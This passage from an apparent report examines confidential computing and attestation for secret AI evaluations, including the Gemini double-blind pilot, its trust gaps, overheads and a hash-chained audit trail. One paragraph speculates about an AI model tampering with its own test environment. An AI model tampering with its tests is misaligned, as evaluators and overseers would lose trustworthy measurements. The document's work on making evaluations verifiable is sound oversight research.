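Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a variation on the fifth step. The machine can receive the encrypted weights, but the enclave gets the developer's key only after attestation succeeds.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The software should therefore be open source and have a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical file. If the host secretly substituted another program, a single outsider could detect it by rebuilding the agreed one and comparing the hashes.

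Some trust is still necessary because the manufacturer and the machine's owner could defeat the protection by working together, and the chip's lowest-level software is closed. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports a security firm's tests of Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips on Google's cloud. Isolation and attestation worked as intended, but the firm found weaknesses that need fixing.

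Hidden code is a harder problem than hidden data. The developer may want to conceal how it runs its model, and the operator how it scores the answers, but a program that nobody else has read could copy the other side's secrets into its own output. Trask and colleagues' answer is to let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would allow adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. A tool checks for the other side that the hidden parts follow this rule. PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, then collects both sides' code and runs it only after both have approved it.

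### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal that used no secrets. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology data set stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and computing the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%.

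Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Its partners were OpenMined, MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI. They called it double-blind because neither side could see the other's material. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from 2025, and it faced two sets of prompts:

- AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test, which has 12,000 public and 12,000 private prompts per language according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
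- The Singapore institute used its own confidential prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AILuminate test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff judged them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

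The partners' technical report describes three weaknesses in that guarantee. First, Google's engineers found it too much work to run the model using only open-source functions, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build uses Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation.

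Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was under test. The security argument depends on the cloud provider not working with the chip manufacturer against a customer, so the pilot gave AVERI weaker protection from Google than the general scheme is meant to provide. Nothing suggests that Google misused its position, though half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

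Trask and colleagues give no scores, number of prompts, running time or cost, so the pilot gives other operators no figures for planning. It does show that two organisations with real secrets were willing to use the method, which is new.

### Research at CAISI

NIST's centre CAISI had signed a research agreement with OpenMined before the Gemini test. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026) of 27 March, the two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, for reasons such as intellectual property or national security. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring AI's effect on productivity. The announcement includes no budget, timetable or list of models.

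The work could matter for a public testbed because CAISI is part of the agency that runs AITE. A government operator could also host the enclave, so that no competitor would own the machines.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time at under 5%, but took the figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the pilot. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) reports negligible delays for private chats once the model is as large as Qwen-32B (32 billion parameters).

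A larger test had a much higher time overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells protected hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38% on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters running on eight chips. Tinfoil notes that this is unusually high for confidential computing. A ten-hour evaluation would take about 13.5 hours at 35% overhead, compared with 10.5 hours at 5%. The test included software that reads the model's internal activity while it runs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluators need to see this activity as well as the model's answers.

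The single chip in the Gemini pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. The largest commercial models need many chips working together. The pattern of messages between those chips could reveal something about the model's structure, and the write-up of the 2024 rehearsal lists this as an open problem.

### What attestation proves

An attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded software with particular hashes, but not that the test is any good. An enclave would have applied FrontierMath's wrong answers as Epoch AI had written them. In the Gemini pilot, attestation also couldn't cover the grading, because AVERI's staff judged the answers outside the enclave.

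An attestation doesn't necessarily identify the model either. The machine hashes the software as it loads, but in the pilot the weights arrived separately. The agreed program would have to hash the weights too and include that hash in the signed result.

Even then, the company could sell a different model from the one tested, or the same model with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that changing the system prompt may change a system's risks. NIST's face recognition test has a similar problem, since the prototypes tested may differ from the products companies sell.

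To close the gap, the company's commercial service would need attestation as well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt it has approved. A buyer could compare the hash of the weights on the leaderboard with the hash from the service. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

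Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a model that tampers with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But they point out that someone with access could change the software after the chip had signed its report. Their idea would work only if the machine kept checking its software during the run.

### An audit trail without the questions

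Hashes can also make the operator's records easier to check. Before opening the test, the operator can publish a hash of the file that contains the questions and answers. Nobody can recover the questions from the hash, but if the operator later changes even one answer, the file will no longer match it. The operator could instead publish one hash per question, which would let it reveal retired questions one at a time. It should then add a long random string to each question before hashing, to stop people from guessing a short question and confirming the guess against the hash.

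For each submission, the operator would sign a record containing:

- the hashes of the question file, the harness and the model's weights
- the settings, such as the temperature and the time limit
- a hash of the model's saved answers
- the score and the date.

Each record would also contain the hash of the one before it. If the operator published the latest hash every week, it couldn't delete or alter an old record without changing every later hash, and anyone who had kept a copy of the published hashes would notice. The log could show how many variants a company had entered, even if the operator kept the scores of unreleased models private for a while.

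It would help if testbeds recorded their runs in the same format. In August 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, announced TRACE, an open format for signed records of what an AI system ran and which policies applied (OPAQUE, 2026). TRACE's supporters include AMD and Intel. The press release doesn't report any use of TRACE in a shared test.

Suppose an outside auditor wants to check a published score of 81%, or 2,430 right answers out of 3,000, for a company called Acme:

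1. The auditor checks the signature on Acme's record and confirms that the record is in the log.
2. The auditor rebuilds the harness from its public source code and compares the hashes.
3. After signing a confidentiality agreement, the auditor receives the question file and compares its hash with the one the operator published before the test opened.
4. The auditor compares the saved answers with their hash and runs the scoring program on them. The result should be exactly 2,430.
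5. Acme loads the same weights into a new enclave, and the auditor reruns 300 of the questions.

The rerun is the only check that requires Acme's cooperation, and it is also the least precise. If answers flipped between pass and fail as often as in the accidental experiment with web-development agents, about 34 of the 300 would change, and the score on the sample would typically move by about 2 points. A rerun could detect a large discrepancy but not a small one.

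The trail can't show whether an employee copied the question file or the operator let a sponsor see it. The trail also depends on the protected machine, which somebody has to examine separately. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) took 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute service, and their review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. That is far more work than an MLPerf audit. A testbed could probably afford to check a few scores each year, but a full security review after every major change might cost more than running the tests.

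### A standing service with many developers

A standing service could reduce the work of reaching agreement, which Trask and colleagues regard as the main bottleneck. Lawyers and engineers start from nothing in a one-off pilot, but a testbed could publish one harness, one interface and one contract, which developers would review once per version. If 100 developers each entered three times a year and every entry took a 28-minute call, as in 2024, the calls would take a manageable 140 hours a year. But the 2024 pilot used GPT-2, a public model, so nobody had to examine secret code. Reviewing each developer's hidden code could take much longer, and Google couldn't meet the strict rules even for one small model.

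Every security patch changes the hashes, so each developer would have to check the new software before sending its weights again. Delaying patches would save this effort but leave known weaknesses open.

Old entries would also be harder to rerun than the containers on TIRA. The operator could store a developer's encrypted weights for years, but it would need the developer's key for every rerun. If the developer refused or went out of business, nobody could run the entry again. The developer could leave the key with a third party in advance, but companies may hesitate to do that for their most valuable models.

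The choice of host also matters because the party that starts the enclave can switch it off, so a developer that hosted its own test could abort an inconvenient run. Google and Microsoft both rent out machines and compete in AI, so either would be an awkward host for rivals. If the operator used its own machines, developers would have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware, but they already trust NIST with their face recognition software.

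An enclave wouldn't remove the need for a rate limit, because the scores still leave it.

The method looks feasible for a testbed that admits a modest number of models small enough for one machine. There is too little evidence to say whether it would work for the largest commercial models. The partners in the 2024 and 2026 trials did not test two rival companies on the same hidden questions, rerun a model months later or settle a disputed score. They did not report any attempt by an independent team to steal the questions or the weights during a test. Agents would be harder to test, because many of their tasks need web access, and any connection that lets a model browse could also leak the questions.
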